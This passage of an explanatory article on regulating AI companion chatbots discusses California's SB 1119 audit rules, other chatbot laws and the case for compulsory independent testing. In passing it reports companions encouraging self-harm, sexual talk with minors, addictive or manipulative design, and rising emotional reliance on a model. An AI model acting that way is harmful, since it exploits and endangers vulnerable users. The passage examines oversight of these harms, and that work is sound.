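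Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that SB 1119 is also the first US law to require independent child safety audits. The bill's August text, as published by GovBuddy, defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with the law. An auditor might therefore confirm that Parlour has a crisis protocol without measuring how its characters talk to a lonely fifteen-year-old. The risk assessment concerns children, so it wouldn't cover harm to Tom.

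Most other US laws follow the earlier pattern. Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and JCOTS found that most proposals combined disclosures, crisis protocols and reports after release. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau that in Britain, the Online Safety Act may cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but manipulative or addictive design is not in itself illegal.

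In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a much stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots couldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. No number of passed tests could prove that, so the bill, read literally, would have come close to banning chatbots for minors.

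### Should independent testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing doubt that companies will look hard enough for faults that make money. Luong told the Bureau that "all the incentives" favoured designs that keep people on an app for longer. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots and noted that companies closely guard the data outsiders would need. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, arguing that the industry can't "simply grade its own homework". She wrote one of two laws that California passed in September 2026 to set standards for independent AI audits and create a register of auditors.

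Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, told the Bureau that chatbots should have to meet safety rules before they reach users, as toys, cars, food and medicines do. The comparison with medicines is weak, because a pill stays the same after approval, while users constantly change Parlour's characters. Toys are a better comparison. An inspector can find a sharp edge without predicting how each child will play, and an independent tester could check how a companion responds to a goodbye or a question about stopping medicine. (For toys that contain chatbots, California chose a four-year ban on products for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.)

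The American Innovators Network opposed SB 1119, arguing that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, but a large company can afford an audit much more easily than a startup. At a hypothetical price of $12,000, an audit would cost Seewa ten years of revenue.

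That is a better argument for making tests cheap than for having none, since an app with 400 users can give the same dangerous advice as one with 4 million. A public body could run a standard set of simulated conversations on each product and charge little more than the computing cost. It would have to keep some of the conversations secret, or developers could tune their products to pass. JCOTS suggests reducing the burden another way, by exempting chatbots that limit continuous use to three hours or don't remember earlier conversations.

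The objection that the tests don't predict enough is harder to answer. OpenAI had far more data than an outside tester would have, yet it failed to foresee the rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4. A regulator that set a pass mark for such a forecast would probably block some harmless products and approve some harmful ones. Parents might also trust an approved companion more than the evidence justified.

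Detecting common faults doesn't require such accurate forecasts, as the goodbye example shows. The case for compulsory testing with published results is therefore strongest for faults that are common and clearly defined. The evidence doesn't support an official certificate that a companion is safe.

Strict rules may also push users towards less careful services. After Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots, smaller developers recruited its former users on Reddit. Dennis Colley, the Canadian developer of HereHaven, told the Bureau that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". These accounts show that some users moved, but not how many or whether they were worse off.

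Suppose a rule halves the rate of harm on a large app, but some users leave for services where the rate is five times the app's original rate. Total harm falls as long as fewer than about 11% of users leave. A testing rule might drive away fewer people than Character.AI's ban did, because users wouldn't notice most of the tests. But they would notice if the company made the companion dull or had it refuse romantic role-play in order to pass the tests.

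Applying the rule to every service would reduce the incentive to move, but regulators would first have to find the small ones. China's app-store checks wouldn't stop a service that people use through a website. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that some users already teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards. A testing rule for companies would do little about a companion that someone builds for their own use.
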